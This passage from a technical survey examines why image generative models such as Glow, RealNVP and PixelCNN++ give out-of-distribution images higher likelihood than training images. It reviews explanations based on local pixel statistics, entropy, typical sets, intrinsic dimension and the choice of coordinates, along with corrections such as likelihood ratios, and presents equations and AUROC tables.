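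Hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of codes, follow the same pattern. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) compares two such models and finds that their features correlate strongly in early layers and less in later ones. The paper suggests that OOD images are in-distribution in their low-level features and unfamiliar only in their semantic content.

All of this evidence is correlational, so Schirrmeister and colleagues also changed the model while keeping the images the same. They built a version of Glow that flattens the image into a vector and uses fully connected layers instead of convolutions, so its design doesn't favour neighbouring pixels.

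| Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST | Bits per dimension | AUROC on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Fully connected | 4.8 | 0.81 |

Fully connected models trained on Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST produced rankings with a correlation of −0.2, compared with 0.85 for the convolutional models. The digits had just as much black background and compressed just as well in both cases, so image properties alone cannot explain the reversal. However, convolution was not the only difference, because the fully connected version also had 8 flow steps per scale instead of 32, and some of its layers kept their random starting values. It was also a far worse model of the data, even though it was the better detector.

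### How a flow predicts pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the preference for local relations to the coupling layers. They worked mainly with RealNVP, an earlier flow than Glow that also consists of such layers. A mask decides which values a layer copies (the visible part, $x_{\text{id}}$) and which it changes (the hidden part, $x_{\text{change}}$):

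$$y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big) \odot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big).$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication value by value, and a neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$.

The stretching term of the log-likelihood is the sum of the values of $s$, so training favours large scales. But a large scale multiplies $x_{\text{change}} + t$, which pushes the code away from zero, where the Gaussian density is highest. A layer can have a large scale and a small code only if $-t$ is close to $x_{\text{change}}$, meaning the network predicts the hidden pixels accurately from the visible ones.

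If the prediction of one pixel is off by $e$, that pixel contributes $s - \tfrac{1}{2}(e\,\exp(s))^2$ to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The scale $\exp(s) = 1/|e|$ maximizes this contribution, giving $-\ln|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 gives about 1.8 nats and an error of 0.01 gives about 4.1. Making the error ten times smaller therefore adds 2.3 nats per pixel, whatever the image shows.

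Such predictions are easy because the usual mask is a checkerboard, so every hidden pixel has visible pixels next to it. The other common mask hides whole channels, but it follows a step that puts neighbouring pixels in different channels, so the network again predicts pixels from their neighbours. In Kirichenko and colleagues' visualisations, a RealNVP trained only on garments fills in the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit very well. A pixel surrounded by black is probably black in either dataset. The scales are largest over the background and large patches of one colour, which gives a common mechanism for the earlier correlations with empty background and compressed length.

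A flow can also pass information between layers. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by training a three-layer flow on Fashion-MNIST with a mask that alternately hides the top and bottom halves of the image, instead of a checkerboard mask. The first layer predicted the bottom half of garments and digits poorly, but the second and third layers predicted their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained only on garments cannot predict the top of a 7 from its bottom, so they infer that the first layer encoded the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could recover it. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation and suspect that it also happens with ordinary masks.

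The resulting codes still resemble the image. A digit's code looks like noise, but the digit's edges are visible in it, and they become clear after averaging the codes of 40 copies of the image with different pixel noise. *The Signal in the Noise* later based a detector on the related finding that OOD images map to noise that is atypical in ways the likelihood does not reflect.

Flows do learn something about image content. Kirichenko and colleagues took a flow trained on CelebA, replaced the part of an image's latent code for the central 10×10 square with random values, and ran the flow backwards. The flow filled the square with a face and left the rest of the image almost unchanged, even when the image was a house number. In another test, they trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, and it separated the two cleanly. House numbers, which weren't used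 in that training, still scored about as high as CIFAR-10. The flow therefore has the capacity to tell datasets apart, but ordinary likelihood training does little to produce that separation.

### Masks and bottlenecks that make copying harder

If easy prediction causes the reversal, then making it harder should help. Kirichenko and colleagues tried two changes to RealNVP.

A new mask, the cycle-mask, divides the image into quadrants and predicts each quadrant from the previous one. Hidden pixels then have few visible neighbours, and information about a quadrant must pass through several layers before it can help to predict that quadrant. In a comparison of flows of the same size with checkerboard, half-image and cycle masks, the simpler OOD images scored higher with the checkerboard, as usual. The half-image mask improved the ranking but did not remove the reversal. With the cycle-mask,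 garments scored above digits on average, but faces remained slightly below house numbers.

The other change was a bottleneck, a pair of layers in the network that computes $s$ and $t$. These layers compress the network's internal values to $l$ numbers and expand them again, so it can no longer reproduce its input in detail. On Fashion-MNIST, garments had higher likelihoods than digits with $l = 100$, 50 and 10. As $l$ fell, the likelihood of the digits dropped while that of the garments stayed the same. With $l = 10$, some of the flow's predictions for the hidden parts of a digit looked like pieces of clothing. On CelebA, the bottleneck narrowed the gap, but SVHN images still had slightly higher likelihoods.

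These experiments support the proposed mechanism better than any correlation does, because disabling the mechanism improves the ranking. They also suggest that it does not fully explain the results for colour photographs, where the reversal never quite disappeared.

Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022) tested the cycle-mask independently in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, with discouraging results. They trained RealNVP on downsized ImageNet photographs and tested it on ImageNet-O, 2,000 photographs that look similar but show classes absent from ImageNet. The plain flow reached an AUROC of about 0.78. Training it to lower the likelihood of some ImageNet-O images reduced this to 0.74, and adding the cycle-mask reduced it further to 0.70. But the plain flow had no reversal to correct, and they did not test the cycle-mask alone. The 0.78 is a little surprising, because images with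 the same local statistics should score about the same. Resizing may be responsible, since it can leave two collections with different amounts of fine detail.

### Amplitude, phase and the mixed images

A different experiment separates fine detail from content without changing the model. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. For a single row of $n$ pixels,

$$x_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} A_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi jk}{n} + \varphi_k\right).$$

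The amplitude $A_k$ is the strength of a wave, and the phase $\varphi_k$ sets where its crests fall. Broad, low-frequency waves make up gradual changes across the row, and narrow, high-frequency waves make up fine detail. In a whole image, the waves run in every direction.

The pixel rows $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ both have an amplitude of 1 at every frequency, so the change in the bright pixel's position appears only in the phases. Edges occur where waves of many frequencies rise together, so the phases determine where the edges lie and what shape they form. *Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shift* (2025) associates amplitude with texture, contrast and lighting, and phase with position and structure. This division is imperfect. *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information* (2025) tested images rebuilt from phase alone and concluded that they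 also carry traces of their source dataset.

Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another to make a mixed image. To a human, the mixed image looks like the one that supplied the phases. They then scored mixed and original images from SVHN and CIFAR-10 with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood of a mixed image had a rank correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied its amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied its phases.

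There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this from a model of local differences. If the last pixel of a row counts as a neighbour of the first, then

$$\sum_j (x_{j+1} - x_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k 4\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{n}\right) A_k^2.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the phases, so swapping them can move every edge in the image without changing the total squared difference between neighbours. The same holds for the total squared difference between each pixel and the mean of its neighbourhood. A Gaussian model of such differences would therefore give a mixed image the same score as the image that supplied its amplitudes, apart from the effects of rounding and clipping. The factor $\sin^2(\pi k/n)$ is largest for the finest waves, so high frequencies contribute most to the total for a given amplitude.

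The experiment is among the best evidence in this debate because it tests content directly against low-level statistics. Its one gap is that a rank correlation does not detect a change that affects all images alike. If mixing lowers every likelihood by a similar amount, the phases could matter a good deal without affecting these figures.

### Subtracting a model of general photographs

Schirrmeister and colleagues derived two corrections from their account. One is Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio with a new background model. They train one network on Tiny Images and another of the same design on the in-distribution data, and score an image by

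$$\log p_{\text{in}}(x) - \log p_{\text{g}}(x),$$

where $p_{\text{g}}$ is the model of general photographs. Both models contain the domain prior, so it should largely cancel and leave what is specific to the training set. A general model also has a practical advantage over one trained on noised images, since it can serve many different training sets.

The difference left after the subtraction is small. The in-distribution model starts as a copy of the general one, and further training on CIFAR-10 lowers its negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 test images from 3.41 to 3.36 bits per dimension. That reduction is only about 150 bits per image, or 1.5% of the total, but using the difference as the score raises Glow's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.939.

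Because the remainder after subtraction is so small, the two models need to make the same kinds of errors. When Schirrmeister and colleagues paired a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 with a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images, the AUROC on SVHN was only 0.166. PixelCNN++ models CIFAR-10 photographs much better than Glow does, but its advantage on SVHN's house numbers is smaller, so the subtraction lowered the scores of the CIFAR-10 photographs more.

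They also added a penalty to the training of the in-distribution model, which lowers its likelihood for general photographs $x_{\text{g}}$:

$$L_{\text{o}} = -\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{g}}(x_{\text{g}}) - \log p_{\text{in}}(x_{\text{g}})}{T}\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability that $x_{\text{g}}$ came from the general collection, while $\lambda = 6{,}000$ sets the strength of the penalty and $T = 1{,}000$ sets its softness. With this penalty, the plain likelihood, with no subtraction, reached 0.955 on SVHN, and the ratio reached 0.986.

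The general photographs may account for much of the performance. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, and it scored 0.93 on SVHN and 0.89 on CIFAR-100. The ratio with the penalty scored 0.845 on CIFAR-100. Ren and colleagues' classifier, trained to separate CIFAR-10 only from noised CIFAR-10 images, scored 0.508 on SVHN.

Low-level features do not cancel completely in the ratio, either. Schirrmeister and colleagues scored 120,000 Tiny Images under the CIFAR-10 model and picked out the top twelve by plain likelihood and by the ratio without the penalty. The twelve with the highest likelihood were images of a single colour. Some of the twelve with the highest ratio showed birds and planes, which are CIFAR-10 classes, but most were still simple and many were blue. The ratio was apparently high for blue skies as well as for planes.

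### Keeping only the last scale of the flow

The other correction needs no second model or extra images. Glow processes an image at three scales. After each of the first two, it sets half of its current values aside as finished parts of the code and passes the other half on to a coarser grid. For a 32×32 colour image, this gives a code $z_1$ of 1,536 numbers from a 16×16 grid, $z_2$ of 768 numbers from an 8×8 grid, and $z_3$ of 768 numbers from a 4×4 grid. The log-likelihood splits into one contribution per scale:

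$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i(x), \qquad c_i(x) = \log p_z(z_i) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right|.$$

In this formula, $h_{i-1}$ is the input to scale $i$ and $y_i$ is its full output, including the half set aside. The detector keeps only $c_3(x)$.

Schirrmeister and colleagues support this choice with three observations. When they combined $z_1$ and $z_2$ from a house number with $z_3$ from a CIFAR-10 photograph and ran the flow backwards, the resulting image showed the object in the photograph. When they held $z_3$ fixed and adjusted the other two parts to maximise the likelihood, the image blurred until only its overall shape was left. When they compared models trained on different datasets, the rankings by $c_3$ had a mean correlation of 0.26, against 0.99 for rankings by the full likelihood. The last scale therefore depends on the training data, which is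 a minimum requirement for a detector.

The AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN show where the reversal arises.

| Part of Glow's log-likelihood | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scales | 0.088 |
| 16×16 grid | 0.070 |
| 8×8 grid | 0.135 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.929 |

The two finer scales are about as badly reversed as the total, and they determine the total because their contributions vary much more from image to image. The last, coarse scale alone does almost as well as the ratio on this pair, but it reached only 0.600 on CIFAR-100. Discarding the fine scales therefore removes most of what causes the detector's errors on house numbers, but the coarse scale is still not very good at recognising unfamiliar objects.

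### Fine detail as an extra input

Cai and Li build on Ren and colleagues' account of background pixels as a confound. Because backgrounds are usually smooth, Cai and Li associate them with low frequencies, and they expect high frequencies to contain the outlines that distinguish one kind of object from another. Their method, frequency-regularized learning, gives the model a fourth input channel containing only the high-frequency detail.

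They extract it with a high-pass filter, which works by subtracting a blurred copy of the image. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the $k \times k$ pixels around it. The weight of a pixel $m$ columns and $n$ rows away is

$$K_\sigma[m,n] = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2+n^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ grows with the size of the window. They convert the image to grey first, which removes colour, and then compute

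$$x_H = \text{grey}(x) - \text{blur}(\text{grey}(x)).$$

For example, with simplified blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the pixel row $(0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)$ becomes $(0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1)$. Subtracting this from the original leaves $(0, 0, -0.25, 0.25, 0, 0)$, which is zero in both the flat black and flat white stretches and nonzero only at the edge.

The model trains on $x_F = [x, x_H]$, the three colour channels plus the filtered one. Apart from the number of input channels, its design hardly changes, so the method applies to VAEs, Glow and PixelCNN++ alike. The detection score builds on Serrà and colleagues' complexity correction, with $L(x)$ as the PNG length:

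$$S_F(x) = -\log p(x_F) - L(x).$$

The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over nine OOD datasets. Its first row is the complexity correction alone.

| Extra channel | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.798 | 0.727 | 0.877 |
| Gaussian filter | 0.906 | 0.802 | 0.920 |
| Fourier transform | 0.860 | 0.809 | 0.893 |
| Haar wavelets | 0.894 | 0.826 | 0.905 |

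All three ways of extracting fine detail improved the average for all three models, so the benefit does not depend on a particular filter. The blur window's size made little difference once it was large enough. When Cai and Li removed the high frequencies from the VAE's source image, the average fell from 0.906 to 0.834.

Another ablation varied the weight of the filtered channel, $x_H$, in the VAE's score. A VAE's decoder scores each value separately, so the contribution of $x_H$ is easy to isolate and scale. A weight of 0 gave 0.798, the same as the complexity correction, while the normal weight of 1 gave 0.906 and a weight of 1.5 gave 0.927.

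This last result raises the question of what the channel contributes. $x_H$ is a function of $x$, so it adds no information, and a perfect probability model would give $x_F$ the same probability as $x$. In a VAE, however, errors in fine detail count twice, once in the colour channels and once in $x_H$. This could help because the model learns outlines better, as Cai and Li intend, and on Fashion-MNIST the VAE's squared error on fine detail fell by more than a third. But it could also help simply by raising the loss on images with a lot of fine detail. A control with a blurred fourth channel, or a second grey copy of the image, would help distinguish these explanations, but Cai and Li's ablations include neither.

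### The amount of fine detail and its arrangement

The apparent contradiction comes partly from two uses of the word "low". The low-level features in the domain-prior account are local, such as differences between neighbouring pixels, and depend heavily on *high* frequencies. The low frequencies that Cai and Li treat as background are broad and smooth. So in the domain-prior account, fine detail causes the failure, while Cai and Li rely on it for their solution.

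The two positions are compatible as claims about images. The amount of high-frequency energy largely determines the likelihood, while the arrangement of the edges conveys the object's shape. The mixed images separate the two, since their scores follow the amplitudes while their appearance follows the phases. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* supports the point about amount directly by blurring 192 photographs of faces at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood under a diffusion model, and stronger blur raised it more. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) cites a similar ordering within ImageNet, where sparse, simple scenes get higher likelihood than dense, textured ones.

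In apparent contrast, *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) reports that its model gives sharper ImageNet images higher probability than blurrier ones. The evidence is a figure of the test images with the highest and lowest densities, which is much weaker evidence than blurring the same image and scoring it again would provide. The two findings may still be compatible, since a sharp picture can have very little fine detail if it has few edges.

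The arrangement of detail can also affect the score from a purely local model. The row $(0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1)$ has two jumps of size 1, if its ends count as neighbours. The row $(0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5)$ has eight jumps of size 0.5. The sum of squared jumps is 2 in both, so a Gaussian model of the jumps scores them equally. In photographs, though, most differences are close to zero and a few are large, so a distribution with a sharp peak and long tails fits them better. If that distribution penalises the absolute size of each jump, the total penalty is 2 for the first row and 4 for the second. The model therefore assigns a higher likelihood to one clean object than to an even texture with the same sum of squared jumps, but this difference doesn't identify the object.

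The remedies are harder to reconcile than the claims, because Schirrmeister and colleagues cancel or discard the contribution of fine detail, while Cai and Li increase it. If the extra channel works by capturing outlines, it should help with unfamiliar objects generally, but the VAE results show a narrower benefit.

| OOD images, VAE trained on CIFAR-10 | Complexity correction | With extra channel |
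|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.167 | 0.925 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.174 | 0.449 |
| SVHN | 0.907 | 0.854 |
| Average of the six other datasets | 0.989 | 0.990 |

Random noise, which has no outlines, accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. Without it, the average rises only from 0.877 to 0.905. The busiest images became easier to flag and smooth house numbers became harder, as expected if the channel mainly makes fine detail add more to the score. The complexity correction had subtracted too much for busy images, and the channel adds some of it back.

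That explanation does not extend to the other models. In Glow, the channel raised the AUROC on MNIST from 0.858 to 0.961 and on Japanese handwritten characters from 0.380 to 0.645, but lowered it on LSUN from 0.213 to 0.114. The AUROCs for PixelCNN++ changed in the same directions. In both models, simple images with strong outlines became easier to flag, which is closer to what Cai and Li intended, and busy scenes became harder to flag. It is unclear why the channel has opposite effects in different models.

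Cai and Li's score, which adds fine detail, does worse on LSUN than the plain likelihood in all three models, mostly because of the PNG subtraction it inherits. Yet LSUN consists of rooms and buildings, and Cai and Li use buildings, set against cats and dogs, to illustrate how outlines reveal unfamiliar content. In Schirrmeister and colleagues' tests, discarding fine detail by keeping only Glow's last scale raised the AUROC on LSUN from 0.693 to 0.828. The two groups' results are not directly comparable, because Cai and Li's plain Glow model already reached 0.890 on this pair.

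Repeating the Fourier experiment on a model trained with the extra channel would be a more direct test. If the model's scores now followed the image that supplied the phases, the channel would have made the likelihood sensitive to shape. If they still followed the amplitudes, the channel would only have changed how strongly the same confound affects the scores.

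## The view that image statistics are symptoms of something deeper

Empty background, low contrast, short compressed files and smooth texture tend to occur in the same images, so it is hard to say which of them raises the likelihood. Another line of work treats them all as side effects and looks for the cause in what a probability density measures, or in how models learn one. Its proponents disagree about whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would still assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

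### Entropy

Write $p^*$ for the training distribution, $q$ for the other source and $p$ for the trained model, as in the variance argument for flows. The entropy of $q$ is $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)]$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x) - \log p(x)]$, measures how badly $p$ describes data from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Adding and subtracting $\log q$ gives

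$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log p] = -H(q) - D(q\,\|\,p).$$

The same step works for $p^*$, and the difference between the two averages is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p] = D(q\,\|\,p) - D(p^*\,\|\,p) + H(q) - H(p^*).$$

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem base their explanation on this identity. Detection works on average when the left-hand side is positive. A detector should respond to the first divergence, which measures how much the distribution of the new data differs from the model's. The second divergence is small if the model fits well. The two entropies do not depend on the model, and if the new data have much lower entropy than the training data, the difference can outweigh the divergences.

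Take a model that fits its training data perfectly, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and new data from a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.9. The divergence is

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \tfrac{3072}{2}\,(0.81 - 1 - \ln 0.81) \approx 32 \text{ nats},$$

and the entropy difference is $3072 \ln 0.9 \approx -324$ nats. The sum is −292, so the narrower data score about 292 nats higher on average, although the model has made no mistake. The variance argument gives the same answer here, but the identity needs no quadratic approximation and holds for any distributions with densities.

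A reversal on average does not guarantee a reversal for most pairs of inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bound the probability of a reversal with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean. If the mean log-likelihood is higher for OOD inputs by $\mu$ and the variances of the two log-likelihoods add up to $\sigma^2$, a random OOD input outscores a random in-distribution input with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the Gaussian example, the variances are 1,536 and about 1,008, so the probability is at least 97%, and the true figure is far closer to 1. The density rule would therefore have an AUROC below 0.03 with a perfect model.

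The identity also suggests why likelihood ratios help. For a background model $r$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p - \log r] = D(q\,\|\,r) - D(q\,\|\,p),$$

and $H(q)$ has dropped out. But this is not enough to make a ratio work. If $r$ is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.9, the training data get an average ratio of about 37 nats and the narrower data −32, which is the right order. If $r$ has standard deviation 1.1, the averages are 26 and 77, and the reversal is back. The entropy cancels in both cases. What matters is whether the background model describes the new data comparatively well, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem state as an assumption.

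For real images, the gaps between the 2018 Glow scores give a rough estimate of the entropy and divergence terms, if we assume that the Glow trained on each dataset models it perfectly. Over a whole image, SVHN has about 4,300 bits less entropy than CIFAR-10, while the divergence is only about 1,000 bits. No Glow is perfect, so the true split is unknown. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, and they name the difficulty of estimating entropy in high dimensions as an obstacle to measuring the split.

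On this view, the compressed length that Serrà and colleagues use to measure complexity is a proxy for entropy. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines the question in tabular data.

### Density without probability mass

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high density to house numbers but has not been seen to generate them. This is possible because the probability of sampling from a region is its density multiplied by its volume. On the same rough estimate, SVHN has about $2^{2.057 \times 3072}$ typical images, and the CIFAR-10 model gives each a probability of about $2^{-2.389 \times 3072}$. Although each of these images is far more probable under the model than a typical photograph, the total probability of generating any of them is only about $2^{-1020}$.

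Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this observation into a test. The thin shell that holds nearly all samples of a high-dimensional Gaussian, far from its dense centre, is an example of a typical set, the set of outcomes whose log-probability is close to the average. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the condition is

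$$\left|\,-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m) - H(p)\,\right| \le \epsilon.$$

The detector estimates $H(p)$ by the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. It then draws many random batches of held-out images from the training distribution and sets $\epsilon$ to the deviation that 99% of the batches stay below. A batch that deviates more, in either direction, is classified as OOD.

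The table shows the share of OOD batches that the test flagged. For the models shown, the test wrongly flagged at most 5% of in-distribution batches, except in single runs where sampling variation pushed the rate slightly higher.

| Model | OOD images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
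| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Ten images from the same source are usually enough to detect a reversal. The method fails in the NotMNIST row at any batch size, because PixelCNN gives those letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as garments. It also failed with a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, whose images had an average likelihood even closer to the training average than unseen faces did. In the entropy identity, the larger divergence and lower entropy happen to cancel in these cases.

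The evidence is weaker when a detector tests one image at a time, as it does in most uses. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, scored each image by how far its likelihood lay from the training median, in either direction. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it on CelebA from 0.88 to 0.77.

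They also give a case that a test of typical distance must miss. Suppose an image's code repeats two numbers, $(a, b, a, b, \dots)$, with $a^2 + b^2 = 2$. Its squared length is what a Gaussian code should have, but the repetition is obvious. Their alternative predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated with one another, which they should not be for familiar images. This white-noise test scored 0.83 on SVHN and 0.97 on CelebA with the same PixelCNN++.

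Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single multivariate Gaussian in place of the neural network. Its likelihood scored 0.02 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, an almost complete reversal of the correct ranking. This contradicts the perfect separation that Just and Ghosal reported for a Gaussian with full covariance, and makes their result look more like an effect of data preparation. The white-noise test on the same Gaussian scored 0.95. A model that captures only correlations between pixel values can therefore reproduce the likelihood failure and, with the white-noise test, correct it. Wang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks do not necessarily test how well a model captures image content.

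*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) raises a more basic objection. For long sequences of independent digits, each with a 75% chance of being 1, the most probable sequence is all ones, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75% ones. Replacing one sequence in the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore give no reason to call the all-ones sequence an anomaly. The objection seems right on this point. People would still be suspicious of a thousand ones in a row, but that is because they can imagine another source that produces such sequences, which is an assumption about the OOD data.

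### Low intrinsic dimension

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a region can have high density but almost no probability mass. Natural images occupy only a thin part of pixel space. Where their intrinsic dimension is low, that part has very little volume, so it can hold almost no probability mass even when a model gives it very high density.

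Their illustration uses two Gaussian clusters in three dimensions. One is a sheet, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.001, and holds 99% of the mass. The other is a thread, with standard deviations of 1, 0.001 and 0.001, and holds 1%. The density at the centre of each cluster is proportional to its mass divided by the product of its standard deviations, which gives 990 for the sheet and 10,000 for the thread. The thread has about ten times the density but produces only 1% of the samples. With thinner threads and more dimensions, the thread's mass can shrink to almost zero while its density remains higher than the sheet's.

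This also explains why the reversal occurs in only one direction. If a model gave high density to data of *higher* dimension than its training data, it would also have to assign them a lot of probability mass, and would then generate them. To explain why the thin region of high density contains house numbers, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that flows respond to relations between neighbouring pixels, which unfamiliar photographs share.

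The detector estimates the dimension at an image from how the flow turns codes into images. It computes how far the image moves when its code moves slightly in each direction, and counts the directions in which the movement exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the counts for training images match a standard estimate based on each image's nearest neighbours. The detector flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its estimated dimension is low.

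| Flow trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.796 | 0.855 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

The AUROCs somewhat overstate the method's performance. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues count the best pair at each rate, which a user could not identify without OOD images. The procedure also can't do worse than likelihood alone, because the second threshold can always be set so low that it flags nothing. Even so, a jump from 0.063 to 0.936 is hard to attribute to the choice of thresholds. In the scatterplots for the Fashion-MNIST flow, digits form a separate cloud with higher likelihood and lower dimension, although neither measure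 on its own separates them.

Dimension and entropy are related, because confining data to fewer dimensions lowers their entropy. Kamkari and colleagues say that their explanation partly agrees with Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's. The two explanations differ on whether the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data overlap. Kamkari and colleagues find it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, in which case a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would assign zero density to SVHN's images of house numbers.

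### The choice of coordinates

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) question whether low density could ever reliably identify anomalous images, because an image's density depends on the representation chosen for it.

Suppose a grey pixel's brightness $x$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so every value has density 1. If a camera stores $x^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2x)$, which is 5.0 for a dark pixel at 0.1 and 0.56 for a bright one at 0.9. If it stores $\sqrt{x}$, the density becomes $2\sqrt{x}$, which is 0.63 for the dark pixel and 1.90 for the bright one. Both formats preserve all the information in $x$, but judged by density, the dark pixel is more normal in the first and the bright pixel is more normal in the second.

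Their first theorem makes this fully general. Choose any continuous positive score $s(x)$ that stays above some minimum, including one that ranks every anomaly above every normal input. Leave all coordinates of $x$ alone except the last, and replace that one with

$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p^*(x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}, t)}{s(x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}, t)}\,dt.$$

This map stretches space by the factor $p^*(x)/s(x)$. The change-of-variables formula divides $p^*(x)$ by this factor, so the new density is $s(x)$. An invertible change to a single coordinate can therefore produce any ranking, even with a perfect model. Another such change turns the data into a uniform distribution on a cube, where every point has the same density, so the typicality test accepts every point.

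Their second theorem shows that fixing the distribution in advance, as flows do when they map images to Gaussian codes, does not avoid the problem. In two or more dimensions, for any normal point and any anomaly, some invertible map swaps the densities of the two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that the codes are Gaussian is therefore not enough to determine which images should be near the centre.

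Le Lan and Dinh also built an example in ordinary pixel colours. Almost all the pixels are near-black, spread over a cube of colours 10 levels wide. About one in a thousand is white, within a cube 1 level wide, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye. But the black pixels are a thousand times as common and spread over a thousand times the volume, so black and white have the same density, and a rule that flags low-density pixels flags only the dark grey ones.

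A ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Using the ratio requires specifying the second density, which Le Lan and Dinh regard as an advantage because it makes a hidden assumption explicit.

The theorems prove that a reversal is possible but give no reason to expect one for SVHN. They also apply to densities, whereas PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabelling those values leaves the probabilities unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that the argument does not carry over directly to discrete probabilities, but point out that someone still has to choose how to divide the inputs into distinct outcomes. The reversal is as severe in PixelCNN++ as in Glow, so the choice of coordinates can hardly be the whole explanation.

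### Estimation error and an impossibility theorem

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the high scores of out-of-distribution images to errors in the models. They argue that nobody expects to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. If that is right, the true density of a house number is zero, and a perfect model would reject every one. This holds in any coordinates, because a point with zero density still has zero density after any invertible map.

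Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise makes every image possible under both distributions. This restores the premise of their theorems, but it does not make a reversal likely in pixel coordinates, because very faint noise adds very little density far from the original images.

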